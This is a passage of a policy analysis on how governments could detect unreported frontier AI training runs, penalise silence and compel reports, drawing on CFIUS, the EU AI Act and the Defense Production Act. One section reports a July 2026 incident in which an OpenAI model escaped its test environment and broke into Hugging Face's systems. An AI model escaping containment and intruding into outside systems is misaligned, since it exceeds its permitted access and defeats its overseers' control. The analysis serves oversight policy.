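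The length of the list depends on the threshold. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that 10²⁵ operations cost about $7 million, so 10²⁶ would cost about $70 million at the same price. Many more companies can afford the smaller sum, so an office that used the EU's threshold would find it much harder to list them all. The list will also grow as chips become cheaper, unless officials raise the threshold.

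Some developers spread a run over several data centres. A rule applied to each site separately might miss a run that was large only in total. Officials watching a company could add up the computing power at all its sites, including those it rents. This would be harder if several organisations contributed computers to one run, because it might be that none of them looked capable of it alone. A law could make whoever coordinates the run responsible for reporting it, but someone would still have to notice that the group existed.

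Foreign developers are harder to watch. Every deal CFIUS reviews involves a business or land in the United States, so there is normally someone within reach of American law to question. A foreign developer training at home may have no American partner apart from a chip supplier or a cloud company. If it uses neither, the government must rely on intelligence, published information and help from other countries. The United States is still better placed than the EU, which has only a minority of the world's large clusters and chip sellers.

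Officials have the least evidence about models that a company uses only internally, because there is no launch to notice and no public product to test. Outsiders may eventually learn about such a model through an incident, as in July 2026, when an OpenAI model escaped its test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a legal analysis on a Chinese news site, says that OpenAI published its official report more than a month later. It adds that, according to safety experts, the team had noticed unusual communications during tests in May and let training continue.

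The incident suggests that people inside a company can know something important about an unreleased model well before anyone outside does, though it does not show that OpenAI had failed to report a training run. A power to question the company in May, or a tip from one of its employees, would have been more useful than satellite imagery.

The US government is planning a system for reporting breaches, hacks and attempts to get round a model's safeguards, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). The leaders of the White House task force tell companies that "delayed notification" will not be tolerated. The task force did not discuss any new laws or rules at its first official meeting, in October. An incident report could at least reveal a model that officials had not known about.

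### The EU's power over models nobody notified

Article 52 of the EU's AI Act is the closest existing counterpart to calling in an unfiled deal. If the European Commission learns of a model that presents systemic risk but whose provider has not notified it, the Commission can designate the model as one with systemic risk. The provider then has the same safety duties as one whose model qualified through a notification.

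*Recital 113*, part of the Act's preamble as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, explains that this covers both models whose providers failed to notify the Commission and models not previously known to meet the conditions. The Commission can therefore bring a model under the rules without showing that the provider did anything wrong. That is useful when an honest developer has misjudged its compute, or when it will take months to establish who knew what.

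The Commission still has to become aware of the model. The AI Office does its own monitoring, and a panel of independent scientists can send it formal alerts. Under the European Commission's *Article 90*, the panel may send an alert when it has reason to suspect that a model meets the conditions for systemic risk or poses a concrete risk at EU level. The alert must give the relevant facts, the panel's reasons and a point of contact at the provider. It can include information the panel has gathered on its own initiative.

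After an alert, the Commission can request documents from the provider or evaluate the model. A July 2026 regulation, described by the law firm Sorainen (2026), sets out the procedure for these evaluations, including how officials get access to a model. The system is new, and the Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* mentions that the panel had only recently held its first meeting. There seems to be no public report yet of the Commission designating a model that a provider had failed to notify.

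The power also may not cover the cases where a search would be most valuable. Huxiu argues that the Act's exclusion of research models creates a gap for models like the one that broke into Hugging Face. If that reading is right, the Commission could learn from a whistleblower about a very large internal model and still be unable to designate it. CFIUS has no similar timing problem, because it can review a deal before or after it closes.

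### Asking how much of the research AI does

A company's internal work would be less hidden if the company had to describe it regularly. *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, October 2026) reports on a framework from Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) that would give the government a closer view of AI's role in developing new models. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint published in August 2026, describes such a system in detail.

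The blueprint covers developers that have started or finished training a model using at least 10²⁶ operations and have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. They would file a confidential report every quarter on how far AI had automated their research and development. If the degree of automation changed materially between reports, they would have to tell the government within four business days of discovering the change. ARI adapted both filings from the reports that public companies file with the US Securities and Exchange Commission.

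Developers would have to report, for each of four categories of research, the share of their compute used by AI systems working autonomously. They would also report how often humans reviewed the results, for example the proportion of AI outputs that a person had examined. ARI prefers these measures because an examiner can check them against company records. Developers could add softer estimates, such as the hours of researchers' time the AI had replaced.

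ARI singles out this subject because automated research could speed up progress in every dangerous area at once, and so outpace the government's schedule for updating safety standards. It also argues that companies now hold the evidence on whether AI can rapidly improve itself, and have reasons to keep it private. A safety incident, a whistleblower or a filing that looked wrong could prompt an examination of a developer. The developer would have to keep the records that examiners needed. It would face penalties for knowingly false statements, but not for correcting an honest mistake or for a truthful disclosure alone.

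The proposal would not require developers to report training runs, and a quarterly report could arrive long after a short run had finished. It also covers only developers that have already started a very large run, so it would not help officials discover an unknown run. It would help a search mainly through the records it requires. If developers must keep auditable figures for the compute they use for automated research, a regulator could extend the requirement to all their compute.

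Suppose a company has 100,000 chips and can show that, over 90 days, 80 percent of their time was used for customers, reported training runs and small experiments. At the speed in the earlier example, the remaining 20 percent would be about 6.2 × 10²⁵ operations, enough for a run well above the EU's threshold. The chips may have been idle or broken during that time, but officials would know how much computing needed an explanation. This method would also work for a developer that updates its models continuously, with no clear start or end to a run.

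Checking a company's chip accounts for unreported training runs depends on knowing how many chips the company really has. A company that left out a whole data centre would appear to have everything in order, so officials would have to compare its reported total with chip sales, cloud contracts and electricity records. Each of those sources is weak evidence of a training run, but together they are fairly good evidence of how many chips a company has.

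### What a small team would need

A government could begin with a register of every organisation that owns or rents enough chips for a reportable run. Staff would build it from public announcements and whatever reports the law required from cloud companies, data centre owners and chip sellers. The staff would need to include engineers who could estimate compute from chip numbers and power use, and tell when a company's explanation did not make sense.

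Suppose the register shows that a company acquired 50,000 chips in January and has reported no training run by June. At the speed in the earlier example, the chips could pass 10²⁶ operations in about 58 days. The company says it uses them all to serve customers. An official could ask for usage logs and check whether the company had nearly enough customers to keep 50,000 chips busy. If it didn't, the team would have a specific question to ask the company and a reason to look at its other records.

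None of this works unless the government can require answers. Article 91 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission demand information from the provider of the model concerned. It does not mention cloud companies or chip sellers, though they may have the only records that the provider did not write itself. CFIUS can subpoena people outside a deal, and a team looking for unreported training runs would have at least as much need to question suppliers.

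The team would also need to set up a confidential channel for tips and make sure that employees of AI companies and data centres knew about it. Staff should be able to reply to an anonymous source, because the first message may leave out the most useful detail, such as the name of a site or the date a run began.

A team watching 15 or even 30 companies for unreported runs could probably be smaller than the EU's evaluation unit, which had 36 staff shortly before enforcement began, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. In the United States, the Institute for Progress' *Preparing for Automated AI R&D* recommends a budget of at least $84 million a year for CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI centre. Both organisations have a much wider remit than searching for unreported runs. The search team would have to grow if the government lowered the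 threshold or also wanted it to examine the models it found.

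## Penalties for silence and the power to undo what was not reported

Searching for unreported deals or training runs deters nobody if those who are caught face no consequences. CFIUS can fine parties who fail to make a mandatory declaration, and the President can order them to undo the deal. AI laws also allow fines, but some of the maximums are very small compared with the cost of training a frontier model, and governments cannot always reverse a model's release.

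### What a missed declaration can cost

Until late 2024, the maximum fine for a missed declaration was $250,000 or the value of the deal, whichever was greater, according to the Code of Federal Regulations' *Penalties and damages* (2022). The Treasury's November 2024 rule raised the $250,000 to $5 million. This increased the maximum fine for a $1 million stake in a start-up from $1 million to $5 million, but left the maximum for a $200 million deal at $200 million.

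The Treasury argued that a higher maximum penalty would deter violations better and that the value of a small deal can be too low to serve as a limit. HieFo, for example, paid only $3 million for a chip business that the government considers sensitive. Congress had set no maximum in the statute, so the Treasury could make the change by regulation.

The same rule raised the maximum fine for a material misstatement in a filing from $250,000 to $5 million. In 2024 CFIUS fined one party $1.25 million, the maximum at the time, for five misstatements that included forged documents and signatures. Five such misstatements could now bring fines of up to $25 million. The higher maximum also covers false answers to questions about an unfiled deal, provided officials asked in writing, set a deadline and warned of the penalty.

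These are upper limits, and a violation need not lead to a fine. Under CFIUS's *Enforcement and Penalty Guidelines*, officials consider how much the violation harmed national security, whether it was careless or deliberate, how senior the people who knew about it were, and how familiar the company was with CFIUS. They also give credit for prompt self-disclosure, taking into account whether they had already found the violation, or were about to, when the company came forward. A company that is still investigating can send a short disclosure first and the details later. The guidelines set no fixed discount, so a company cannot calculate in advance how much disclosure will reduce its fine.

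### Three findings and no published fine

CFIUS reported a formal finding in 2024, apparently its first, that parties had failed to make a mandatory declaration. It made two more in 2025 and was still investigating other possible failures that companies had disclosed themselves.

None of CFIUS's published fines was for a missed declaration, as Morgan Lewis' *CFIUS Annual Report for 2024* (2025) noted after the first finding. The Treasury Department's *CFIUS Enforcement* describes nine fines between 2018 and 2024. Eight were for breaches of conditions or orders, and the other was for the forged documents. T-Mobile paid the largest, $60 million, for failing to prevent unauthorised access to sensitive data and failing to report some incidents promptly.

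The annual report for 2025 gives no total for fines, but the law firm Pillsbury warns that this does not mean there were none. The figures for 2024 support that caution. CFIUS counted five fines that year, but the Treasury's page describes only four cases. CFIUS may have counted one case as two fines because it involved several parties, or it may have imposed a fine that it never described.

The findings may also have ended without a fine. The Treasury sometimes sends a letter recording the violation and takes no further action. It gives the example of a first-time offender that missed a declaration, where the violation did no harm and had little potential to. CFIUS can hold such a letter against the company if it breaks the rules again.

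Law firms disagree about enforcement that year. Wiley's *CFIUS 2025 Annual Report* (2026) describes a "less strident enforcement posture", while Morgan Lewis sees no retreat and points to the two findings. Both could be right, since CFIUS may be looking harder for missed declarations while punishing other violations less. But investors deciding whether to declare a deal still have no published example of a fine for failing to do so.

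### When filing is cheaper than silence

An investor that cares only about money will file if the expected fine is greater than the cost of filing and waiting. The expected fine is the chance of being caught and fined, multiplied by the size of the fine.

Suppose that filing a $200 million deal would cost the parties $1 million in legal fees and delay, and that CFIUS would approve it. Suppose also that a party that didn't file would have a 10 percent chance of being caught and fined the maximum, $200 million. The expected fine would then be $20 million, far more than the cost of filing. The real chance of discovery is unknown, but even at 0.5 percent the expected fine would equal the $1 million cost of filing.

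The result changes if CFIUS rarely imposes fines. Suppose it still discovers one silent party in ten but fines only one in ten of those, at $5 million each. The expected fine is then 0.1 × 0.1 × $5 million, or $50,000, and silence is cheaper than filing. The maximum fine therefore matters less than whether investors believe CFIUS will impose it.

The 2024 rule makes the most difference to small deals. If declaring a $1 million stake costs $150,000 and the chance of a maximum fine is again 10 percent, the expected fine is $100,000 under the old rule, which is too low to make filing worthwhile, and $500,000 under the new one.

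### Fines for AI developers

California's SB 53 allows fines on large frontier developers of up to $1 million per violation, such as failing to publish a release report. New York's RAISE Act allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The European Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July, would have allowed fines of up to $1 million per violation of its reporting rules and counted each day as a separate violation.

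At the price Erben and colleagues cited, a run of 10²⁶ operations costs about $70 million. A run of 10²⁷, roughly the size one outsider estimated for Anthropic's Mythos, would cost about $700 million. Cheaper chips have probably reduced both figures since. The table compares the fines with the cost of the larger run. It assumes that a developer that fails to report has a 50 percent chance of being caught and paying the maximum, because officials would have only a short list of companies to watch. It also assumes a turnover of $20 billion and, for the FRONTIER Act, a report that is 90 days late.

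| Law | Maximum fine | Expected fine | Maximum as a share of a $700 million run |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | $1 million | $0.5 million | 0.14% |
| New York, first violation | $1 million | $0.5 million | 0.14% |
| New York, later violation | $3 million | $1.5 million | 0.43% |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | $90 million | $45 million | 13% |
| EU | $600 million | $300 million | 86% |

Of the four laws, only the EU's requires developers to notify officials because a model has crossed a compute threshold. The American fines are for omitting release reports, risk summaries or incident reports.

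California's maximum fine of $1 million looks small for the largest companies. If Epoch AI is right that Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, the fine equals about 13 minutes of that spending. But a small fine may be enough when reporting is cheap. If preparing a report costs $100,000, an expected fine of $500,000 for not filing makes the report worthwhile. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes SB 53 as a way to gather evidence about AI risks for future policy, and modest fines could serve that purpose as long as developers have little to lose by reporting.

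These penalties would not be enough to enforce a waiting period. A $70 million run that lasts 100 days costs $700,000 a day, so leaving the chips idle for 30 days would cost $21 million. If the chance of being caught were 50 percent, the fine would have to exceed $42 million before a developer weighing only the money would wait. California's and New York's maximums for a single violation are far too low. The EU's maximum would be high enough for a company with a turnover above $1.4 billion, and the FRONTIER Act's would reach $42 million after 42 days. Developers that planned ahead could keep their chips in use during the wait, so a smaller fine would be enough for them.

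A developer may also want to avoid the duties that follow a report. In the EU, notifying the Commission brings continuing safety duties, which can cost far more than the notification itself, so the fine has to outweigh those costs too.

Turnover is a poor basis for fining a start-up that has raised billions but sold little, since the maximum fine in the EU could be only €15 million. The CFIUS rule suggests a better basis, because its maximum penalty rises with the value of the deal. An AI law could similarly set the maximum at the cost of the unreported training run or a fixed sum, whichever was greater. Officials could estimate that cost from the chip records they would already need to establish the run's size. The maximum would rise as training runs grew, and a company could not lower it by keeping the model for internal use.

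Daily fines give a developer that has missed a deadline a reason to report sooner, but they can also discourage it from reporting at all once it is very late. After a year, the maximum fine under the FRONTIER Act would have been $365 million, and a developer that thought officials would never find out might have preferred to stay silent. A large, published discount for self-disclosure would reduce this problem and reassure developers more than CFIUS's unspecified credit does.

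The FRONTIER Act set a much lower fine, $10,000 a day, for operating a frontier model without registering. Large developers had to register, and a company qualified as one only if it had spent at least $1 billion on AI development in three years, or over $900,000 a day on average. The fine would have been about 1 percent of that. However, the registration rules were in the same section as the reporting rules, and the $1 million fine applied to any violation of that section. A court might have had to decide whether the government could seek the larger fine for failing to register.

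### Undoing a deal

CFIUS cannot fine parties for not reporting a deal they did not have to declare, but they risk a forced sale, which can come years later.

Suppose the buyer in the $200 million deal expects to gain $40 million from it and sees a 10 percent chance that the government would block it. Filing costs $1 million plus a 10 percent chance of losing the $40 million, for an expected cost of $5 million. If the buyer stays silent and the government later orders a sale, assume the buyer loses the $40 million gain and another $60 million because it has to sell cheaply. If the deal is so public that officials are 90 percent likely to examine it, silence has an expected cost of 0.9 × 0.1 × $100 million, or $9 million, so filing is cheaper. If officials are only 10 percent likely to examine it, the expected cost of silence falls to $1 million, and silence is cheaper.

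The power to undo deals therefore encourages voluntary filing mainly when the deal is easy to find. Cautious investors and lenders may want certainty even when silence has the lower expected cost, which would make the threat more effective than calculated here. For a hidden deal, compulsory filing backed by a credible fine can provide the missing incentive. In the example, a maximum fine would raise the expected cost of silence from $1 million to $21 million, even with a 10 percent chance of discovery.

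Undoing a deal can take a long time. In 2023 CFIUS fined one party $100,000 and another $200,000 because foreign owners had not sold their interests by the agreed deadlines. Officials took account of the difficult market during the pandemic, but the delay left the security risk in place. The Treasury has found that some parties respond slowly when it proposes conditions. Since December 2024, officials have been able to set response deadlines as short as three business days. CFIUS can also suspend a pending deal or impose temporary conditions while it examines a case.

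### Withdrawing a model

A developer that runs a model on its own servers can switch it off within hours, much faster than an investor can sell a company. An emergency order under the July FRONTIER Act would normally also have covered modified versions of the model and models the developer later trained substantially on the original's outputs. Violating an order could have cost $10 million a day, and wilful violators could have faced up to ten years in prison.

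But the Secretary of Commerce could have issued such an order only because of an imminent catastrophic risk, so a missing report would not have been enough. For a missing report, the Attorney General could have asked a court for a fine and an order to comply, which would most naturally have meant publishing the report. CFIUS also needs a security reason to undo a deal, but it does not have to show that a catastrophe is imminent.

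Withdrawing a popular model would also hurt people who had done nothing wrong. A hospital or software company might have built its own systems around the model and need months to replace it. Officials would be reluctant to withdraw the model over a missed filing, and developers would know that. The threat of withdrawal is most credible soon after release, before many customers depend on the model.

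If the developer has published the weights, an order can stop it from distributing more copies, and websites may agree to remove theirs. Neither step deletes copies people have already downloaded. Orders under the FRONTIER Act would have bound the developer, its affiliates and successors, and others who knowingly acted with them. They generally would not have covered a stranger independently running a downloaded copy, even a modified one.

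Nobody can recover the time and electricity used in a finished training run, but if the weights have not left the company, the government could still order it to lock them away or delete them. Deletion has a precedent. In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, required the photo storage company Everalbum to delete facial recognition models it had developed using customers' photos. Deletion would deprive an AI developer of a very expensive product, so the threat could deter more than a fine would. But staff would keep what they had learned from the run, and inspectors would struggle to prove that no copy remained.

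A temporary freeze would be easier to justify. If officials discovered an unreported model, the law could bar the developer from publishing the model's weights or offering it to new customers until they had examined it. Existing customers could keep using it unless officials found a serious danger. The freeze would resemble CFIUS's temporary conditions. The developer would also lose the time it had hoped to gain by not reporting.

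CFIUS can also require a party that has broken the rules to file its future deals for up to five years, including deals it would not otherwise have to declare. An AI regulator could similarly require a developer that had hidden a training run to report every run above a much lower threshold for five years. This would be useful even if the hidden model's weights were already public, because it does not depend on reversing anything.

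### Rewards for developers that report

The CFIUS safe harbour protects a cleared deal only from CFIUS and the President, not from other regulators or from lawsuits by injured people. A safe harbour for AI developers could be equally narrow. After examining a reported model, officials could promise not to restrict it over a risk they had accepted, provided the developer had described that risk accurately.

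Such a promise would be harder to keep for a model than for a deal, because users often discover new abilities after release and developers keep modifying their models. It would need to lapse if important new evidence appeared or the developer changed the model substantially, which would make it less valuable to developers. A more dependable promise would be not to fine a developer that reported a run on time and honestly underestimated its compute.

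Faster treatment could be worth more. If a law imposed a 30-day wait before training and cut it to ten days for developers with a good reporting record, a developer whose chips would sit idle during the wait would save 20 days at $700,000 a day, or $14 million. CFIUS's planned fast track for known investors similarly offers speed in exchange for information. This is risky because the developers with the longest records are also likely to build the models with the most new abilities. Officials could reduce the paperwork for these developers without shortening the safety tests.

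The strongest objection is to a reward that includes protection from lawsuits. A developer that could not be sued would have less reason to prevent harm, and people injured by its model might get no compensation. A report shows only that the developer told the government something. Officials might have misunderstood it, or lacked the staff to examine it or the power to act on it.

The July FRONTIER Act shows how broad such protection can be, although it protected private assessors rather than developers. Nobody could have sued a licensed assessor over a catastrophe caused by a model it had assessed, unless the assessor's wilful misconduct had caused death or serious physical injury. The plaintiff would have had to prove this by "clear and convincing evidence", a higher standard than usual in civil cases. An assessor that followed the rules could not have been guilty of wilful misconduct.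 The Commerce Department could have revoked the licence of an assessor that did poor work, but that would not have compensated anyone.

Developers are also reasonably concerned that if they report a danger candidly, an injured person's lawyers may later use the report as evidence that the developer knew about it. A law could keep the report out of court but let injured people obtain the developer's original test results and internal messages. Developers could then write frankly to the government, and an injured person could still prove what the developer had known.

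## The legal power to demand a report from a domestic developer

A developer fined for not reporting could argue in court that the government had no authority to require the report. Investors would struggle to make that argument against CFIUS, because Congress made filing compulsory by statute. No federal statute yet requires AI developers to report training runs, so a President who wanted such reports would have to rely on an older law.

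### Two powers in one act

CFIUS and President Biden's 2023 order both relied on the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950 to organise American industry for the Korean War. CFIUS used section 721, which lets the President block or undo foreign investments. Congress added compulsory filing to that section in 2018. The order used section 705, which lets the President collect information from "any person" where this is necessary or appropriate to administer the act.

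Section 721 applies only to transactions that involve a foreign party, so it does not cover an American company that trains a model with its own money. If a foreign fund invests in the company, CFIUS can impose conditions, but only to address risks from the investment. The Institute for Law & AI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a survey written while Biden's order was in force, therefore ranks CFIUS review among the less promising ways to oversee AI.

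Section 721 is also permanent, whereas section 705 expires unless Congress renews it. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026) reports at least 53 renewals since 1950 and a lapse in October and November 2025. The latest extension, in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), runs until 11 December 2026. By its own terms, the section 705 power continues for two years after the act lapses. But the power exists to help administer the act, so a company could question whether anything remained to administer after a lapse.

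### The argument over the 2023 order

An executive order can bind private companies only if the Constitution or a statute gives the President that power, as the law firm Morrison Foerster's *The AI Executive Order* explains. In 1952 the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing steel mills during the Korean War because he had no such authority. Biden's order cited the Defense Production Act without naming a section, but section 705 was the main one that fitted.

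Its defenders can point to how broadly Congress wrote section 705. In 2003 Congress added a sentence confirming that the power covers studies of whether American industry can support national defence, which the act defines to include homeland security and the protection of critical infrastructure. BIS has long used section 705 to survey industries that matter to defence, and it surveyed the AI sector in 1994. BIS presented its 2024 proposal as an amendment to its rules for such surveys.

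The Institute for Law & AI considered two common objections "legally dubious": that the act is about production rather than restriction, and that AI is not a national emergency. A company that reports a training run can still carry it out, and section 705 does not require an emergency. But the institute found the order unusual because it required developers to keep reporting indefinitely, whereas earlier surveys had recorded an industry's condition at one time. The institute also noted that President George H. W. Bush said in 1992 that collecting such data in peacetime would "intrude inappropriately into the lives of Americans".

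Critics read section 705 more narrowly. Mehra (2025), in *Executive Orders on AI*, a paper for the free-market Mercatus Center, argues that the President may collect information only to serve the act's purpose of ensuring that the country has the goods and services it needs for defence. AI was not in short supply, and Mehra thought the reports were better suited to planning future regulation. On this view, the government must show a clear "nexus", or connection, between each demand and national defence.

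Mehra also suggests that courts might apply the major questions doctrine, under which they expect clear permission from Congress before an agency uses a power of vast economic or political significance. Rozenshtein (2026) says in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* that the Supreme Court recently used this doctrine to strike down the core of President Trump's emergency tariffs.

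The economic part of that argument looks weak for a reporting duty. BIS expected its proposed rule to take companies a total of 5,000 hours a year. At $200 an hour, that would cost $1 million a year, which is very little for an industry that spends billions on computing. Mehra gives no dollar figure and relies partly on the cost of delayed products, but the proposed rule did not require anyone to wait.

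The demand for a nexus is harder to dismiss, and how much it matters depends on what BIS asks. Questions about who owns the largest computing clusters, and how well they are protected, are close to an ordinary industrial survey. A question about whether a model could help terrorists make a biological weapon is further from one, although BIS could argue that it concerns homeland security. Mehra also objects to the order's concern with fraud, discrimination and job losses. It is fair to object to using a defence law for those purposes, but BIS's proposed questions concentrated on training plans, security and dangerous abilities.

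President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before any court had ruled on the dispute. The revocation left open whether section 705 allows recurring reports and how closely each question must relate to defence.

### What a President could do alone

A President could sign a new order at any time while section 705 is in force, and BIS could send developers another survey. Whether a court upheld the demand would depend largely on what information BIS requested.

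A one-time survey of the largest developers' chips, security and training plans would be the easiest to defend. Even Mehra thinks courts would probably defer to an order requiring AI companies to disclose security vulnerabilities to guard against foreign adversaries, if the order addressed specific threats and real defence needs. Quarterly reports with no end date would be easier to challenge, because BIS has little history of collecting them.

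Compulsory testing would be harder still. *Kicking the Tires* (Ball and Frazier 2026) concludes that none of the act's powers clearly lets the government force a company to hand over a model for vetting. It calls the part that contains section 705 a "potpourri" of provisions meant mainly to help administer the act. This argument is about access to models, so it is a weaker objection to requiring a short report on training compute. A waiting period would go beyond section 705, because a power to obtain information does not include a power to delay work.

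The act has stronger powers in Title I, which lets the President make companies accept government contracts and put them ahead of other work. In February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the act against Anthropic, which did not want the military to use its AI for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. Rozenshtein thinks Hegseth probably had Title I in mind, and calls using it an enormous escalation from Biden's reporting duty. Biden's use of the act would make it harder for an AI company to argue that the act does not apply to AI.

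In theory, Title I could even support a partial licensing system. The Institute for Law & AI describes how the government might allocate scarce AI chips only to companies that met its requirements. It considers this unlikely and says it would use the law more aggressively than ever before. According to Rozenshtein, the government used its allocation powers to ration metals during the Korean War and to redirect medical supplies during the coronavirus pandemic, but those powers remain largely untested.

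A restored duty would also be weakly enforced, because the maximum fine for refusing to provide information under section 705 is $10,000, which is trivial beside a $70 million training run. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), a House bill would raise the maximum to $100,000 and extend the act to September 2031. The House Financial Services Committee approved the bill 41 to 0 in April, but by August it had no companion bill in the Senate.

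The next President could also revoke the order, as Trump did on the day he took office. A survey under section 705 is therefore a reasonable way to learn quickly what developers are doing, but a lasting duty to report needs a statute. Congress's power to regulate interstate commerce almost certainly covers frontier developers, because they sell their products nationwide. The law firm WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) predicts that AI will top the agenda of the new Congress in January 2027, when Democrats will hold majorities in both chambers.

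### Compelled reports and free speech

A statute would settle whether the government had authority to demand reports, but the First Amendment would still limit what the government could require developers to report. The amendment protects companies as well as individuals, and it covers the right not to speak.

Governments can nevertheless require businesses to disclose a good deal. Under the Supreme Court's 1985 decision in *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel*, they can require businesses to give customers "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about what they sell, if the requirement is reasonable and not unduly burdensome. Courts have also allowed agencies to require factual reports that only the agency will see. In *Full Value Advisors v. SEC* (2011), a federal appeals court in Washington rejected an investment manager's objection to reporting its holdings to the Securities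 and Exchange Commission, partly because the commission was the only audience.

Courts can block a reporting law under the First Amendment even if the reports are confidential. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, blocked a state requirement that online businesses assess how their services might expose children to harm and give the assessments to state officials on request. Businesses did not have to publish the assessments, but the court still applied the First Amendment because the law made them form and state opinions on a controversial subject. A few weeks later, in *X Corp. v. Bonta*, it blocked a requirement that social media companies report how they defined and moderated categories such as hate speech.

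These decisions suggest a difference, for an AI reporting law, between asking for measurements and asking for judgements. The number of chips in a run, its start date and its estimated compute are facts, even if the estimate is uncertain. A developer asked how likely its model is to cause a catastrophe has to give an opinion, and could liken itself to the businesses in *NetChoice*. The comparison is imperfect because that case concerned content children might see online, and a model's ability to design a virus has much less to do with anyone's protected speech. An agency could still reduce the legal risk by asking for test results and how the developer obtained them, then making the judgement itself.

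The main case on AI disclosure so far concerns public statements. California's AB 2013, in force since January 2026, requires developers of generative AI systems to post a summary of their training data on their websites. Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026) says the summary must address at least 12 topics. Elon Musk's company xAI sued in December 2025, arguing that the law compelled speech and destroyed trade secrets. Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, considers the law modest but thinks the case is worth following because it previews constitutional arguments.

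In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continued. The lawyer Loring (2026) points out that the judge found only that xAI had failed to show it was likely to win, not that the law was constitutional. xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit. The Knight First Amendment Institute, which litigates on free speech, has asked the court to apply a relaxed standard to laws requiring accurate information about commercial products. In a July brief in *X.AI LLC v. Bonta* (2026), other outside parties argue that disclosures about training data are commercial speech, which xAI disputes.

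A win for xAI would threaten the public release reports that California's SB 53 requires more directly than it would threaten a confidential report on a training run. Its trade secret claim also threatens public reports more directly. xAI called its datasets "valuable precisely because they are not public", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). A dataset described only to an agency keeps that value unless officials leak or publish the description.

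In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), a case about data that pesticide makers had given to the government, the Supreme Court held that the government might owe compensation if it disclosed trade secrets after promising to protect them. The Defense Production Act already requires officials to keep most information collected under section 705 confidential. The maximum fine for breaking that rule is also $10,000, and the House bill would raise it to $100,000. Either sum is small compared with what a competitor might pay for the plans of a frontier model, so developers have good reason to ask how the agency will secure its computers.

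### Does notification grow into licensing?

Supporters of a reporting duty can argue that it interferes with developers less than any other compulsory oversight and gives the government enough information to decide whether it needs to do more. Opponents expect the government to keep asking for more until developers need permission. The history of CFIUS seems at first to support the opponents, because the committee began as an adviser and can now fine companies and refer their deals to the President, who can undo them.

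Congress gave the President the power to block deals in 1988 and made some filings compulsory only 30 years later, so the powers of US investment review did not grow in the order that opponents fear. The duty to file was meant to bring in cases where the government could use a power it already had. Filing has not since become licensing. FIRRMA did not include the compulsory approval that some policymakers wanted, and in 2020 the Treasury replaced the industry test with one that applied to fewer investors and countries.

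Congress expanded CFIUS's powers in response to Japanese purchases and later to Chinese ones, and would probably have done so regardless of what companies were filing. Opponents could reply that a reporting system makes the next expansion easier, because the government already has the staff, the definitions and a list of companies. That is plausible, but compulsory filing is only eight years old, so the history of CFIUS is not enough to judge it.

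The Treasury's rules on American investment abroad are a better example for opponents. If the Treasury adopts its October 2026 draft, many investments in Chinese AI companies will have gone in about two years from requiring notification to being prohibited. But the rules target a rival country, so they may be weak evidence of how the government would treat American developers.

The Defense Production Act has also expanded. In *The Defense Production Act*, an essay for the libertarian Cato Institute, Grabow (2026) argues that a law for wartime production has become a general tool for intervening in the economy. Congress added energy production to the act's definition of national defence in 1980, emergency preparedness in 1994 and critical infrastructure in 2003. The act's expiry dates gave Congress regular chances to narrow it but evidently did not stop it from growing.

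Recent AI policy shows that a promise in an executive order may give developers little protection. Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026) notes that the June order creates no mandatory licensing, pre-clearance or permitting requirement. By July, the administration had reportedly asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 and at first limit access to a small group of approved organisations. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *License to Model* (2026) observes that the request, if the reports are accurate, is another sign that oversight is growing through existing powers and informal coordination. By December, members of Congress had proposed requiring approval before release.

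In this case, pressure to require approval grew even though no federal rule compelled developers to report training runs. New AI abilities and that summer's security incidents probably explain more of it than any reporting. Ball and Frazier hoped that voluntary testing would keep a mandatory system "off the table", but legislators proposed one anyway.

Limits written into a statute are stronger, because an agency cannot remove them. The July text of the FRONTIER Act, for example, did not let the Commerce Department use registration as a licence, and it put time limits on emergency orders. A reporting law could forbid officials to delay a run merely because a developer had reported it. If Congress also wanted officials to be able to stop a dangerous model, it could grant that power separately and require evidence of danger. A later Congress could change either rule, but only openly and by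 a vote.

Mehra also worries that officials who depend on large AI companies for technical knowledge may write rules that are too expensive for start-ups. The 2024 proposal would have done little such harm because, as Wilson Sonsini reported, it covered only a few well-resourced companies. A start-up able to pay for a $70 million training run could also spare an employee for two months to prepare the reports. The risk would increase if the threshold stayed at 10²⁶ operations while computing became cheaper, or if Congress attached audits and safety duties to the same threshold. A developer with 50 staff could probably manage a form, but might have to delay its first large model to prepare for an audit.
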